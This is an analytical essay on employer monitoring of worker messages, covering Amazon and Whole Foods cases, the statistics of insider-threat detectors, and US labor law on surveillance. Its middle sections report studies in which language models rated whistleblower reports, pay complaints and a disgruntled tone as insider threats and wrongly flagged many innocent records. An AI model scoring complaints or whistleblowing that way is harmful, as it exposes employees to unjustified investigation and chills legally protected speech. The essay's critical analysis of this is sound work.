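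The chat app Amazon considered in 2022 is more instructive about software, because the blocked words came from a plan to keep workers happy. The Intercept's *Leaked* (2022) describes internal documents about a program in which warehouse staff would praise one another in posts called "Shout-Outs" and earn virtual stars. Executives hoped the program would reduce turnover, but they worried about posts that would "generate negative sentiments". The plan therefore included the blocking filter, called an "auto bad word monitor", and let managers suppress other posts.

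The list began with profanity and grew to cover much more. Besides the words about unions and pay, it included "living wage", "petition", "committee", "fairness", "ethics", "restrooms" and the phrase "This is concerning". It also included "bullying" and "harassment", so the filter would have blocked an employee trying to report either one. An employer could produce such a list without looking for unions, though it is hard to explain "union", "coalition" and "unite" as words blocked only to keep conversation pleasant.

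Amazon disputed the report. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had not approved the program and might never launch it. The spokesperson also said there were "no plans for many of the words" to be screened, and that only offensive or harassing words might be. The Intercept then changed its headline and article to stress that the app was still in planning. Amazon's statement left open that it might screen some of the words, and the company did not specify which.

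Business Insider reported in 2020 that Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, used a heat map to score each of its 510 stores on the risk of unionizing. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, the score drew on more than two dozen metrics, including employee "loyalty", turnover, racial diversity and calls to a human resources "tipline". Frerick and colleagues also list distance from a union office and recorded violations of workplace safety rules. According to an internal document quoted by Gizmodo, "early identification" let the company direct resources to "the highest need locations".

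Whole Foods replied that it recognized its employees' right to decide whether they wanted a union, according to Moguldom. Amazon had not commented on the map when Gizmodo wrote about it.

The heat map scored stores, and none of the reported metrics required anyone to read a message. It could still harm employees, for instance if one phoned the tipline about an unsafe freezer and so raised the store's score. In a letter to Whole Foods published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2020), senators objected that using data from "anonymous" tip lines defeated their purpose as a safe place for whistleblowers. Safety violations raise a similar problem, because the software treated them as a sign that a store's employees might organize, which is probably accurate since dangerous conditions give employees a reason to do so.

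### Federal staff and language hostile to the president

The most serious allegation about AI and dissent in the US concerns federal employees. In April 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then led by Elon Musk, was using AI to monitor staff. The monitoring reportedly covered Microsoft Teams and looked for language hostile to Trump or Musk.

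Reuters relied on two people with knowledge of the matter and a third, familiar with the EPA, who said staff "have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". All three described what officials had said, but none described seeing the software, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone had installed it. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Using Musk’s AI to Loyalty Test Neutral Civil Servants* later reported that officials were using Musk's chatbot Grok to find disloyal employees, although Reuters had said it could not establish how DOGE used Grok.

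In its first statement to Reuters, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve its administration but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. The statement did not directly address surveillance. The agency told The Daily Beast that the reporting was "categorically false" and that it was "not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings, or calendar entries". The general denial covers everything Reuters reported, but the specific one leaves out chat and email, which were central to the allegation.

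In May 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the groups behind Frerick and colleagues' paper, filed records requests with the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where The Guardian had reported similar monitoring. EPIC (2025) asked who was carrying out the surveillance and what systems they were using.

Staff received the warning whether or not the software existed. One manager reportedly told employees to "be careful what you say, what you type and what you do". People who believe a model is reading their messages may stop writing them, so an employer can discourage dissent just by announcing that it monitors them. The National Labor Relations Act does not cover EPA staff because they are public employees.

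### What employers used in union campaigns

Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, examined technology's role in employers' resistance to organizing campaigns at Amazon, at Starbucks and among graduate workers at Boston University. They collected 142 public documents, including news reports, labor board filings and organizers' own accounts, and coded each instance in which technology helped the employer. Four tactics appeared in all three campaigns.

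In this scheme, surveillance means tracking workers or inferring things about them. "Spacing" is keeping workers apart, for example by using scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores. "Screaming" is flooding workers with anti-union messages through apps and email they need for work. "Scabbing" is using technology to replace striking workers, as when Amazon reroutes orders away from a warehouse on strike.

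Surveillance was the most frequent tactic in each campaign, with 16 instances at Amazon, 10 at Starbucks and 7 at Boston University. Much of it happened outside the employer's own systems. Reiber and colleagues cite reports that Amazon monitored workers' private Facebook groups as well as internal employee communications. They also cite labor board documents describing how the Starbucks media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on union-related posts. Frerick and colleagues describe a similar case at the meal-kit company HelloFresh, which reportedly tracked social media posts about a union campaign and flagged them as spam.

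During a strike at Boston University, the university required graduate workers to complete a weekly online form stating that they had worked, or lose their pay. It had first planned to have advisors and administrators report who was striking. The form let the university track the strike in each department week by week without a classifier.

The paper is better evidence of how employers have used technology than of how often they have. Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which reporters had already described technology playing a significant part, and they searched with terms such as "union busting". They left out employers' statements, which they considered unreliable, so readers don't learn how the companies would answer most of the claims. They disclose these choices, and also that the first author took part in the organizing at Boston University and wrote some of the documents in the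 collection.

Frerick and colleagues cite a rise in employer surveillance from 14 to 32 percent of union elections. The figures come from *In Solidarity* (Bronfenbrenner, 2022), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives by a labor researcher at Cornell University. They cover elections in which the lead union organizer reported any type of employer surveillance, not only the electronic surveillance that Frerick and colleagues describe, and compare elections held in 1999–2003 with those held between January 2016 and June 2021.

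The later number rests on a survey of 286 lead organizers, 47 percent of those the researchers could contact, and Bronfenbrenner called the results preliminary. The types overlap, since one employer can use several:

- Cameras appeared in 18 percent of elections and surveillance of workers' social media in 13 percent.
- Electronic surveillance, a group that included key cards, ID badges, phone apps and location tracking, appeared in 11 percent.
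- Surveillance through the employer's own computers or phones, the entry closest to communication monitoring, appeared in 2 percent.

The earlier survey has no such breakdown, so nobody can say how much each type grew. Part of the rise could also come from the wording of the questions, because people tend to report more when a survey names specific things. Bronfenbrenner attributes the increase to electronic surveillance and social media, and thinks the figures are a large undercount because some monitoring goes unnoticed. Undercounting is most likely for software that reads messages, because organizers can't see it.

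Harsher tactics became less common over the same period. Organizers reported that employers had fired union activists in 14 percent of elections, down from 34 percent. Bronfenbrenner attributes the decline partly to unions moving to industries where employers resist less, yet surveillance grew despite that shift. Unions won 59 percent of the elections with surveillance and 73 percent of those without it. Employers who watch their staff tend to use other tactics too, so surveillance may not have caused the gap.

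## How often the detectors are wrong

Insider-threat software misses some thieves and flags some innocent people. For employees who discuss pay or report fraud, these false positives matter most, because a flag leads an investigator to open their messages.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Researchers describe a detector's errors with a few standard measures:

- Recall is the share of real thieves that the detector flags.
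- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who really are thieves.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common thieves are among everyone scanned. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom 5 are stealing data. It buys a detector that flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. On average the detector flags 4.5 thieves and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent employees, so only about 4 percent of its alerts are right. These numbers are invented, but the same formula applies to any search:

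precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Even if a much better detector wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of innocent staff, only about 31 percent of its alerts would be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could flag no more than about one innocent employee in 2,200.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this problem. The first detector is 99 percent accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99.95 percent accurate.

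A detector with 4 percent precision can still be useful. An investigator who checks its 105 alerts will find four or five thieves, while one who checks 105 employees at random will usually find none. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how much its alerts harm the other hundred people. A quick look at a file log does them little harm, but the harm may be much greater if an investigator reads their private complaints or if the software restricts their access before anyone has reviewed the alert.

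The 1 percent rate also covers only one round of scanning. If the software judged everyone afresh each month and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 11 percent of innocent staff at least once a year. In practice, the same people's habits probably set it off repeatedly, so it would wrongly flag fewer people, but each of them more often.

A detector can also have a low overall false-positive rate and still wrongly flag one group far more often than others. Suppose 300 of about 10,000 innocent employees complain about management in chat, and the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of them but only 0.7 percent of the rest. That produces 30 false alerts about the employees who complain and roughly 68 about everyone else. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, yet 3 percent of the staff would account for about 30 percent of the false alerts.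 Those employees would be about 14 times as likely as their colleagues to face an unjustified investigation.

### Test data with too many thieves

Companies rarely release records of real insider cases, so researchers mostly test detectors on synthetic data. The standard dataset is CERT, which Carnegie Mellon University first released in 2013. It simulates 500 days of logons, web visits, emails, file transfers and device use at a large organization, including a few employees who steal or commit sabotage.

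In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are malicious insiders. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 are. They call the result a "performance bubble", because detectors that do well when malicious insiders are common may do badly when they are rare.

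With 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, the same hypothetical detector would have a precision of about 87 percent on version 4.2 but about 10 percent on version 6.2.

The simulated crimes also affect what a model learns. In one scenario, an employee browses job sites, approaches competitors for work and then steals data on a thumb drive. In another, an employee uploads data to WikiLeaks before leaving. Real thieves do such things, but job seekers and whistleblowers who steal nothing do some of them too. A model can learn the difference only if the data also contains plenty of people who browse job sites and take nothing. Jurišić and Tomičić found several studies that used the dataset's personality profiles to weight the scores of people with supposedly risk-prone traits.

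### How language models perform

In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to generate 385 system log entries, 4 of which showed an insider threat. They then had Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o each search the log for threats three times.

Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o found all four threats every time. Sonnet 3.7 also flagged between 35 and 42 of the 381 ordinary entries, and GPT-4o flagged between 165 and 174. In a control set of 385 entries with no threats, Sonnet 3.7 flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177. Finding all four threats is weak evidence that the models rarely miss one, because a detector that misses half of all threats would still catch all four about one time in 16. The entries may also have been easier for Sonnet 3.7 to classify because it had generated them.

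Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, reported much better results for a system developed partly at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. The system combines the votes of several language models, weighted by their past performance, and repeatedly rewrites its instructions to improve its score. On CERT 4.2, it had a recall of 98.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent.

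Following earlier papers, Li and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 harmless records. Judging by their published rates, about 24 percent of the records in the version 4.2 test were malicious, and about 43 percent in the version 5.2 test. They refined the instructions using 4,000 records from version 4.2, which may have made that test easier.

Their comparison of individual models is more informative. One 32-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless records in version 4.2 but only 2 percent in version 5.2. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrongly flagged about 64 percent in both versions. An employer that changes the model behind its detector, or the kind of logs it reads, therefore can't assume the old error rate still holds.

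Li and colleagues also deployed the system in Xiaohongshu's security center, where they say it can cut the log samples that staff must analyze by about 90 percent, but they give no error rate with that figure. In serious cases, the system can revoke an employee's access to the internal network before a person examines the case, so a false positive could lock out an innocent employee.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DMFI*, trained two copies of a small language model, DeepSeek-R1 7B. One judged the text of emails and web pages, and the other judged a summary of what the person did, when and on which device. A small neural network combined the scores. When tested on users who were not in the training data, the system had a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, the lowest in these studies. But the researchers kept roughly four harmless daily sessions for each malicious one, while the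 full version 5.2 dataset has 10,328 malicious records among nearly 80 million.

In one of their examples, a user logs on at 1:34 a.m., connects a storage device at 6:18 and visits wikileaks.org eight minutes later. The dataset's text for the WikiLeaks page is "spy bait bait distort evade", which the model rates 0.83 out of 1 for abnormality. It rates the text for an Amazon page, "design through draws private", 0.07. These ratings give very little indication of how the model would treat an angry paragraph about unpaid overtime.

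*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, August 2026) tested language models that had not been trained on the task. The study split each user's log into overlapping windows of ten events. One model gave each window 17 risk scores, for things like after-hours activity or access that did not fit the person's job, and another used the sequence of scores to label each window. The best version had a recall of 94 percent and a precision of 49 percent.

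That precision is barely better than the 46 percent that flagging every window would achieve, which is the share of test windows that were malicious. The published figures imply that the best version flagged about 86 percent of the harmless windows. Every harmless window came from one of 99 users who were malicious at some other time, so the test contained no innocent employees. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower on a realistic stream of activity.

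The last column of the table shows what the detectors' precision would be if one item in 2,000 were malicious, as in the example of 5 thieves among 10,000 staff. These figures are calculated from the studies' published rates. An item is a log entry, a daily session or a window of events, depending on the study.

| Study | Malicious share of test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 2,000 |
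|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman and colleagues, Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gelman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1% | 100% | 45% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues, CERT 5.2 | about 43% | 99% | 1.9% | 98% | 2.5% |
| Kong and colleagues, CERT 5.2 | about 20% | 94% | 1.1% | 95% | 4% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues, CERT 5.2 | 46% | 94% | about 86% | 49% | under 0.1% |

These are rough estimates, since a detector's error rates could be different on real data. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may make far fewer mistakes. But even the lowest false-positive rate in the table would have to fall more than twentyfold for half of the alerts to be right.

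### When a complaint counts as a threat

Precision and recall depend on who decides what a threat is. If the person labeling the test data counts a complaint as a threat, a detector that flags complaints will look accurate.

Gelman and Hastings (2025), in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, looked for threats in reviews that employees post about their employers. They took 10.8 million reviews from the job site Glassdoor, kept the 1.8 million that contained terms such as "toxic", "fraud" or "pay", and drew 385 at random. One expert scored these from 0 to 1, where a lower score meant a greater threat:

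| Score | Threat level | Signs the expert looked for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | Critical | Revenge, clear intent to do harm, or knowledge that could damage systems, finances or reputation |
| 0.2–0.4 | High | Objections to policy or managerial malfeasance, antipathy, or a wish to work elsewhere |
| 0.4–0.6 | Medium | Minor policy disagreements and specific criticism |
| 0.6–0.8 | Low | General criticism and common concerns, most often pay |
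| 0.8–1.0 | Nominal | A neutral or positive attitude |

This scale counts criticism of an employer as a sign of threat. It was written for reviews, but it is easy to apply to the three invented messages. The accountant who tells the SEC about false sales records would rate as a high threat for objecting to managerial malfeasance, or as critical for knowing something that could damage the company's reputation. The analyst who writes to a recruiter would rate as high for wanting to leave. The engineer's pay complaint would rate as low, although naming exact salaries and a manager might raise it to medium. The scale can therefore rate a specific complaint as a greater threat than a vague one, even though specific complaints are usually more useful to anyone trying to fix the problem.

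Gelman and Hastings then had Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o score the same reviews and 385 that Sonnet 3.5 had written. One synthetic review praised the elevator and the water cooler, then alleged "Data manipulated to hide problems" and pressure to misrepresent findings. Sonnet 3.5 scored it 0.15 and GPT-4o 0.10, both in the critical range. Sonnet 3.5's explanation was that such conditions "could motivate malicious insider actions". A real employee who wrote this might be describing fraud, and reporting it to a regulator could be legally protected.

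The models may mostly have measured how negative each review was. They were instructed to score "insider threat sentiment" on a scale from completely negative to completely positive. The instructions for writing the synthetic reviews specified only how positive or negative each should be, and did not mention threats. The models' scores were within about 0.09 of those targets on average, which shows that they can recognize an unhappy review.

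On the real reviews, the models' scores differed from the expert's by about 0.25 on average, more than the width of a threat level, even after the researchers corrected several of the expert's mistakes. The models were sometimes more lenient than the expert. One developer wrote that the company paid very well but that no amount of money was "enough". The expert scored this 0.12, a critical threat, while GPT-4o gave it 0.75 and Sonnet 3.5 gave it 0.85. Nobody knew whether any of the reviewers had harmed an employer, so the study measures agreement with one person's opinion and cannot give a false-positive rate.

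Gelman and Hastings present the method as a way for organizations to gauge their overall risk and improve their policies, and the reviews were anonymous. But the same instructions would work just as well on messages with names attached.

The same problem appears in a newer test that includes chat messages. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates 51 days at a company with three employees who posed a risk. One accidentally published a password or similar credential, and the main scores leave this person out. Another stole data. The third was a "disgruntled" employee who wrote passive-aggressive Slack messages, logged on at odd hours and read other departments' work tickets. The benchmark counts this employee as a true threat, even though they took nothing.

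Ten language models first scanned a period before any wrongdoing had occurred. Most of them flagged one of the 48 employees, a rate of 2.1 percent, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81.3 percent. In the main test, all ten rated both the thief and the disgruntled employee as suspicious or a likely threat. Eight also flagged an employee whose account the thief had hijacked after a scam phone call, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Devstral 2 cleared the victim.

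Flynt gives those two models a perfect score. They accused two people, so an employer that did not consider the disgruntled employee a threat would count only half of their accusations as correct, and only a third of those made by the other eight models.

None of the ten models earned credit for noticing that the disgruntled employee had read other departments' tickets. They did earn credit for noticing the tone of the employee's messages and the odd hours. Flynt deliberately made the thief's messages neutral, and eight models earned credit for citing that tone as evidence. In this benchmark, either an annoyed or an unusually calm tone can count against an employee.

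### Messages that the tests leave out

Few tests use messages that real employees wrote to one another. One source is the archive of about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes experiments on 33,218 messages that remained after filtering. They came from a labeled collection of Enron emails made for testing spam filters, so the labels separate spam from legitimate mail and do not identify employees who meant to harm the company.

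The same work includes 2,000 synthetic emails about running buildings and equipment, 300 of which are harmless messages written to look risky, such as a request for remote access that the company has approved. These are a good test of whether a detector responds to a message's meaning or only to certain words. However, they cover routine security work, not employees' grievances.

Newer synthetic data is more varied but does not fill this gap. Chimera, which uses language-model agents to simulate staff, covers 15 types of insider attack at a technology company, a finance corporation and a medical institution, according to its page *Dataset and Source Code*. Flynt reports that existing detectors' average score on a measure combining precision and recall was 0.83 on Chimera's data, compared with 0.99 on the older CERT data. The drop suggests that the CERT scores were inflated, but it does not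 show which innocent employees the detectors flagged.

None of these studies reports a separate error rate for messages about pay, organizing or whistleblowing. The job reviews and Flynt's Slack messages come closest, but both include some complaints as signs of threat, so they can't show how often a detector wrongly flags one. Other researchers or vendors may have measured this rate without publishing it or under a different name. Until such a measurement is available, the gap between 10 percent and 0.7 percent in the worked example remains an assumption.

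A fair test would be hard to build, but possible. Researchers could write harmless messages about wages and unsafe conditions, mix them with ordinary chat of similar length, and compare how often the detector flags each group. They could not always tell from the text alone whether the law protects a message, but they could still measure whether these topics set off more alerts. An employer would need to know that before trusting a filter for protected speech.

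### What vendors publish about accuracy

Vendors publish little that would help employers estimate how many innocent people their software will flag. Microsoft's description of its newer message classifiers, for example, omits the false-positive rate, which an employer needs to make that estimate. Even with a rate, the employer would need to know whether it applies to each message or to each person over a year. Average performance is also not enough to judge triage agents, because an agent that ranks alerts well on average can still rank complaints too high.

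Figures about saved work, like Xiaohongshu's 90 percent, show how much material staff no longer read, not how often the detector is wrong. A system could save that much work while missing thieves or repeatedly flagging the same innocent people. Jurišić and Tomičić found that academic papers also rarely report how many alerts an analyst must review to find one insider.

An employer could estimate precision from its own closed cases by calculating the share of alerts that led to confirmed wrongdoing. It would need careful records, because an investigator who dismisses hundreds of alerts at once has not checked each one. Reviewing a random sample of the dismissed alerts would show roughly how many concerned pay, grievances or reports of misconduct. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the employer does not know about the wrongdoing that the software missed.

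## When reading employee messages breaks US labor law

Whether monitoring employee messages breaks US labor law depends more on why the employer is looking and what its conduct leads employees to believe than on how accurate the detector is. Section 8(a)(1) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who exercise their Section 7 rights. Neither section mentions surveillance, so the NLRB and the courts have worked out the rules case by case. Most of the leading cases involve managers, guards and cameras, so they apply to a classifier only by analogy.

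### Ordinary observation and unusual watching

An employer may notice union activity that takes place openly on or near its property, but it breaks the law if it does something out of the ordinary to watch that activity. Frerick and colleagues list conduct that the Board has found unlawful, such as watching employees through binoculars, posting guards where there were none before, and starting to sit with workers on their breaks during a campaign.

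In *Century Linen & Uniform, Inc* (April 2026), the NLRB dismissed a surveillance claim against a laundry company in New York State. A supervisor who usually drove the company bus had pulled up at a public gas station while a union agent was talking to employees there, and the two "kind of locked eyes". The Board dismissed the claim because the employees had met in the open, the supervisor was doing his normal job, and nothing suggested that he had taken special note of them. It contrasted this with an older case in which a manager came in on a Saturday, normally a day off, and watched a union meeting from a doorway.

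A private chat between two colleagues is a poor match for a meeting at a gas station, because the colleagues have not chosen to talk in front of a manager. An employer would answer that staff know the company scans its chat system. *Century Linen* does not settle which view is right.

A follow-up question can be unlawful even if the employer learned the information innocently. In the same case, another supervisor overheard employees talking about a ballot and asked one of them whether the paperwork had arrived. The Board found the question to be unlawful interrogation, partly because its purpose was to learn about union activity. An investigator who reads a flagged message and then asks its author about a meeting it mentions runs a similar risk.

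Employers are also responsible for what contractors do as their agents. In July 2026 the Board upheld findings against Amazon over two contracted security guards in Staten Island, according to the NLRB (2026). One had watched an employee's union activity, and the other had given employees the impression of surveillance. An outside firm that reviews alerts on an employer's instructions could also be its agent.

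### The impression of surveillance

An employer can violate the National Labor Relations Act by leading reasonable employees to think that it is watching their protected activity, even if it isn't. In one case that Frerick and colleagues cite, it made no difference whether a supervisor's video camera had a tape in it. The test is objective, so it doesn't depend on the manager's intentions or on whether a particular employee was actually afraid. A manager who warns staff that "we can see your chats about the union" may therefore violate the Act even if the company's software has never flagged such a chat.

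Board members can disagree about whether a supervisor's remark breaks the law. The day after the encounter at the gas station, a different supervisor went to an employee's machine, lowered her voice, and asked whether the employee had heard that the union representative was there and what the visit was for. The two Republican members thought her question only confirmed that the bus driver had seen something in plain view. David Prouty, the Democrat, would have found a violation, because an employee would assume that the driver had reported the visit and that managers were taking note.

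In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a narrower view of the impression-of-surveillance theory than the Board had. Higginson (2026) wrote for the court in *Starbucks Corporation versus National Labor Relations Board*. The case began with individual staff reviews at a Starbucks in Wichita, Kansas, in April 2022. The manager told one employee that she was aware of talk about organizing in the store, and told another that a vote for a union would affect everyone there. The Board found that these remarks created an impression of surveillance because employees had discussed the union only outside work and the manager had not explained how she knew.

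The court refused to enforce that finding. One employee had testified that she would "sit out there" with co-workers when they discussed organizing, and the court took "out there" to mean the open, main area of the store. It also rejected the argument that raising the union in a review was suspiciously unusual, since these were the first reviews after the campaign began. It found that a manager's general awareness of organizing was not coercive. The court ruled against the company on only one point, agreeing that the manager had unlawfully threatened a pregnant employee by saying that her benefits could not be guaranteed if she was interested in organizing.

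The ruling could affect cases well beyond the court's three states. The store was in Kansas, outside the Fifth Circuit, but the Act lets a company seek review in any circuit where it does business, so national employers can often choose this court.

The court's reasoning is less useful to an employer that learns about organizing from software. The Wichita manager revealed only that she had heard talk. The court distinguished an earlier case in which supervisors said a company "spy" had attended union meetings. A manager who repeats a phrase from a private chat, or names the people in it, is much closer to the "spy" case.

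### Monitoring that began before the organizing

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) looks for a change in the employer's behavior, so a practice that began before any organizing is hard to portray as a response to it. In a 1980 case that the NLRB cited in *Century Linen*, managers had long stood in the parking lot at the end of the day to say goodbye to staff, and they could keep doing so after union supporters began handing out leaflets there. Similarly, a rule that has scanned outgoing email for three years is hard to portray as a response to a new union campaign.

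The employer loses that advantage if it uses the old system to monitor organizers. As the NLRB's General Counsel, Abruzzo (2022) wrote in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* that, under existing law, an employer violates the Act if it introduces new monitoring in response to protected activity or uses technology it already has to discover that activity. She cited a 2018 decision against AdvancePierre Foods, which had reviewed footage from its break-room security camera to watch an employee distribute union literature. The review was unlawful even though the camera was already there, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2020. The equivalent for messages would be to search an existing archive for the people behind a petition.

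Frerick and colleagues object that this approach encourages employers to install invasive monitoring early. That incentive exists because a company that scans every message from its first day has a better defense than one that adds a much narrower search after a petition begins to circulate. But starting early protects only the routine scanning, and the employer can still break the law by how it uses the results.

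If employees already have a union, the employer must bargain over introducing tracking technology and using the data it collects, as Abruzzo noted, citing a case in which the brewer Anheuser-Busch installed cameras without bargaining. An employer can therefore violate the Act by installing a scanning tool in a unionized office without bargaining, even if it bought the tool only to catch thieves and nobody uses it to look for union activity.

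A separate federal law generally requires employers to tell the Labor Department when they pay for surveillance technology to gather information about employees' or a union's activities in a labor dispute. They report this spending on Form LM-10.

### Why rules on work email matter

The Board has changed its position on whether employees may use company systems to organize. In *Purple Communications* (2014), it held that employees who already used email for their jobs could generally use it for protected communication outside working time. The Board called email a new "natural gathering place", according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's summary, *NLRB Limits Employers’ Ability to Restrict Employee Email Use During Nonworking Time*. It thought its earlier rule had given too much weight to employers' property rights, because an email system, unlike a bulletin board or a copier, does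 not fill up or run out.

The Board reversed itself in December 2019, when a 3–1 majority held in *Caesars Entertainment* that the Act does not entitle employees to organize on their employer's email or other IT systems, according to The Verge's *Labor board rolls back employee email rights after Google recommendation* (2019). The Board kept an exception for workplaces where employees have no other reasonable way to communicate with one another.

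*Caesars* lets an employer limit email and chat to work purposes. The engineer who compared salaries with a teammate could then be breaking a valid rule against nonwork messages, whatever their topic. The employer still can't single out union messages, for example by letting employees campaign against a union on company chat while stopping others from campaigning for one.

An employer's right to restrict use of its systems does not give it the right to search them for union organizers. *Caesars* concerned who may use the equipment and did not repeal the surveillance rules. Even in *Purple Communications*, when the Board was at its most generous to employees, it accepted that employers could monitor their email systems for legitimate reasons. But it warned them not to increase monitoring during an organizing campaign or focus it on union activists. The same limit follows from the camera cases.

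The present General Counsel announced in a February memo, *Case Handling Guidance* (GC 26-03; Carey, 2026), that her office would stop asking the Board to revisit *Caesars*. According to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*, in the fall of 2026 the Board upheld a Tesla rule restricting the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organizing. The Board applied a 2019 ruling that the agency's former top prosecutor had wanted to revisit, a description that fits *Caesars*.

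### Three searches tested against the rules

The doctrine gives a fairly clear answer for two kinds of search and an uncomfortable one for a third.

Suppose the engineer's employer wrote a rule years ago that flags dollar amounts to stop payroll data from leaking, and it now flags the message "I'm on $94,000 and the new hire got $108,000". The scan and the alert are probably lawful because the employer adopted the rule for an ordinary security reason before anyone was organizing. An investigator who opens the message, sees two colleagues comparing pay and closes the alert has probably done nothing wrong either. The legal risk arises if the investigator forwards the names to the engineer's manager or starts using the rule to find out who else is talking about pay.

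The answer could also change if the software blocks the message or warns the engineer that salaries are confidential. Employees would reasonably take that as an instruction not to discuss their pay. Carey gave an outright ban on discussing wages as an example of a violation her staff should still pursue. An employer can protect the payroll file, but a filter that cannot distinguish that file from conversations about pay may also block those conversations, which a lawyer would not have let the handbook prohibit.

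**Adding a prompt that flags "union" during a union campaign** is the clearest violation, because the employer has started a new search in response to protected activity in order to find that activity. The settings may preserve the evidence, since the prompt's date and wording show when the employer started looking and for what. The search is unlawful even if the employer punishes no one, and it is no defense that the term was badly chosen and also matches "credit union" and "European Union".

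The employer's best remaining argument is that employees didn't know they were being watched. Abruzzo, relying on a 1941 appeals court decision, wrote that surveillance of protected activity is unlawful whether open or secret. But Higginson noted that two other appeals courts had read the Fifth Circuit's precedents to mean that surveillance alone, without evidence of its consequence, does not violate the Act. The Fifth Circuit also has a 1963 precedent that treats an employer's secret surveillance as coercive, and it did not have to choose between the two lines of precedent in the Starbucks case. An employer that secretly searched for organizers would have a weak case before the Board and a somewhat better one in some courts.

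An employer might turn on a "disgruntlement" classifier two years before any organizing campaign, apply it to everyone, and want only to prevent sabotage. That employer has a security reason and did not change its monitoring when the campaign began. It can also argue that it is not looking for protected activity, because much workplace anger has no legal protection. In May 2026 the Board upheld a judge's decision that an Apple developer was unprotected when she sent mass emails and Slack messages about her personal issues with management, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported that the judge had classed her complaints as "personal gripes".

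However, the classifier will predictably collect shared complaints too, for the same reason that Forcepoint's list of negative words would have flagged a colleague "disappointed" by a pay gap. The legal test asks about the effect on a reasonable employee, so an innocent purpose is not a complete defense. The messages are also private, which weakens the comparison with open activity. Even so, the employer would probably win a challenge to the classifier alone, because the case law gives so much weight to whether the employer did anything unusual, and software that runs all the time becomes routine.

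Small changes in monitoring can undo that defense. After a petition appears at one site, an administrator might lower the alert threshold there or add a reviewer for its messages. An analyst might realize a flagged thread is about a union and keep reading to see who joins in. Any of these acts would resemble AdvancePierre's review of its camera footage. If monthly reports show that many alerts concern pay, the employer will also find it harder to call the results accidental, though the Board might still treat the scanning as an established practice.

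These answers assume that the facts become known. Federal law does not generally require employers to tell employees about such monitoring, as Frerick and colleagues point out, so a worker may have no way to learn that a prompt exists or when someone wrote it.

### The 2022 proposal to presume a violation

Abruzzo wanted the Board to consider how monitoring affects employees, whether or not the employer had changed anything. She sent her memo, GC 23-02, to the NLRB's regional offices on October 31, 2022. Part of it restated existing law, including the rules on redirected cameras, and the rest set out what she would "urge the Board" to adopt.

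Abruzzo based her argument on Board cases recognizing that employees need to talk to one another at work and may keep their union activity from their employer. She reasoned that constant electronic monitoring can prevent both. Employees who think software reads everything may never start talking about pay, so the employer would have no campaign to retaliate against. The Board had already ruled against an employer that fired an employee in a "preemptive strike" to stop discussion of wages before it began, and Abruzzo thought monitoring could have a similar effect.

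The proposed test had four steps:

1. The General Counsel would show that the employer's monitoring and automated management, "viewed as a whole", tended to hinder a reasonable employee's protected activity or make it impossible. The Board would then presume a violation.
2. The employer could answer by showing that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, meaning that no method less damaging to employees' rights would meet it.
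3. If the employer succeeded, the Board would balance that need against the employees' rights.
4. If the need outweighed the rights, the employer could continue but would have to tell employees which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information. It could keep them secret only if it proved special circumstances.

Under the existing rules, an employer using the disgruntlement classifier can point out that it started early and treated everyone alike. Under the proposal, treating everyone alike would have counted against it, because the presumption would have rested on the practice as a whole, and software that reads every private complaint could deter a reasonable employee from complaining. The employer would then have had to explain why it could not prevent sabotage by watching file transfers, or by limiting the classifier to the few people who can shut down critical systems.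 It might well have failed to justify rejecting those alternatives.

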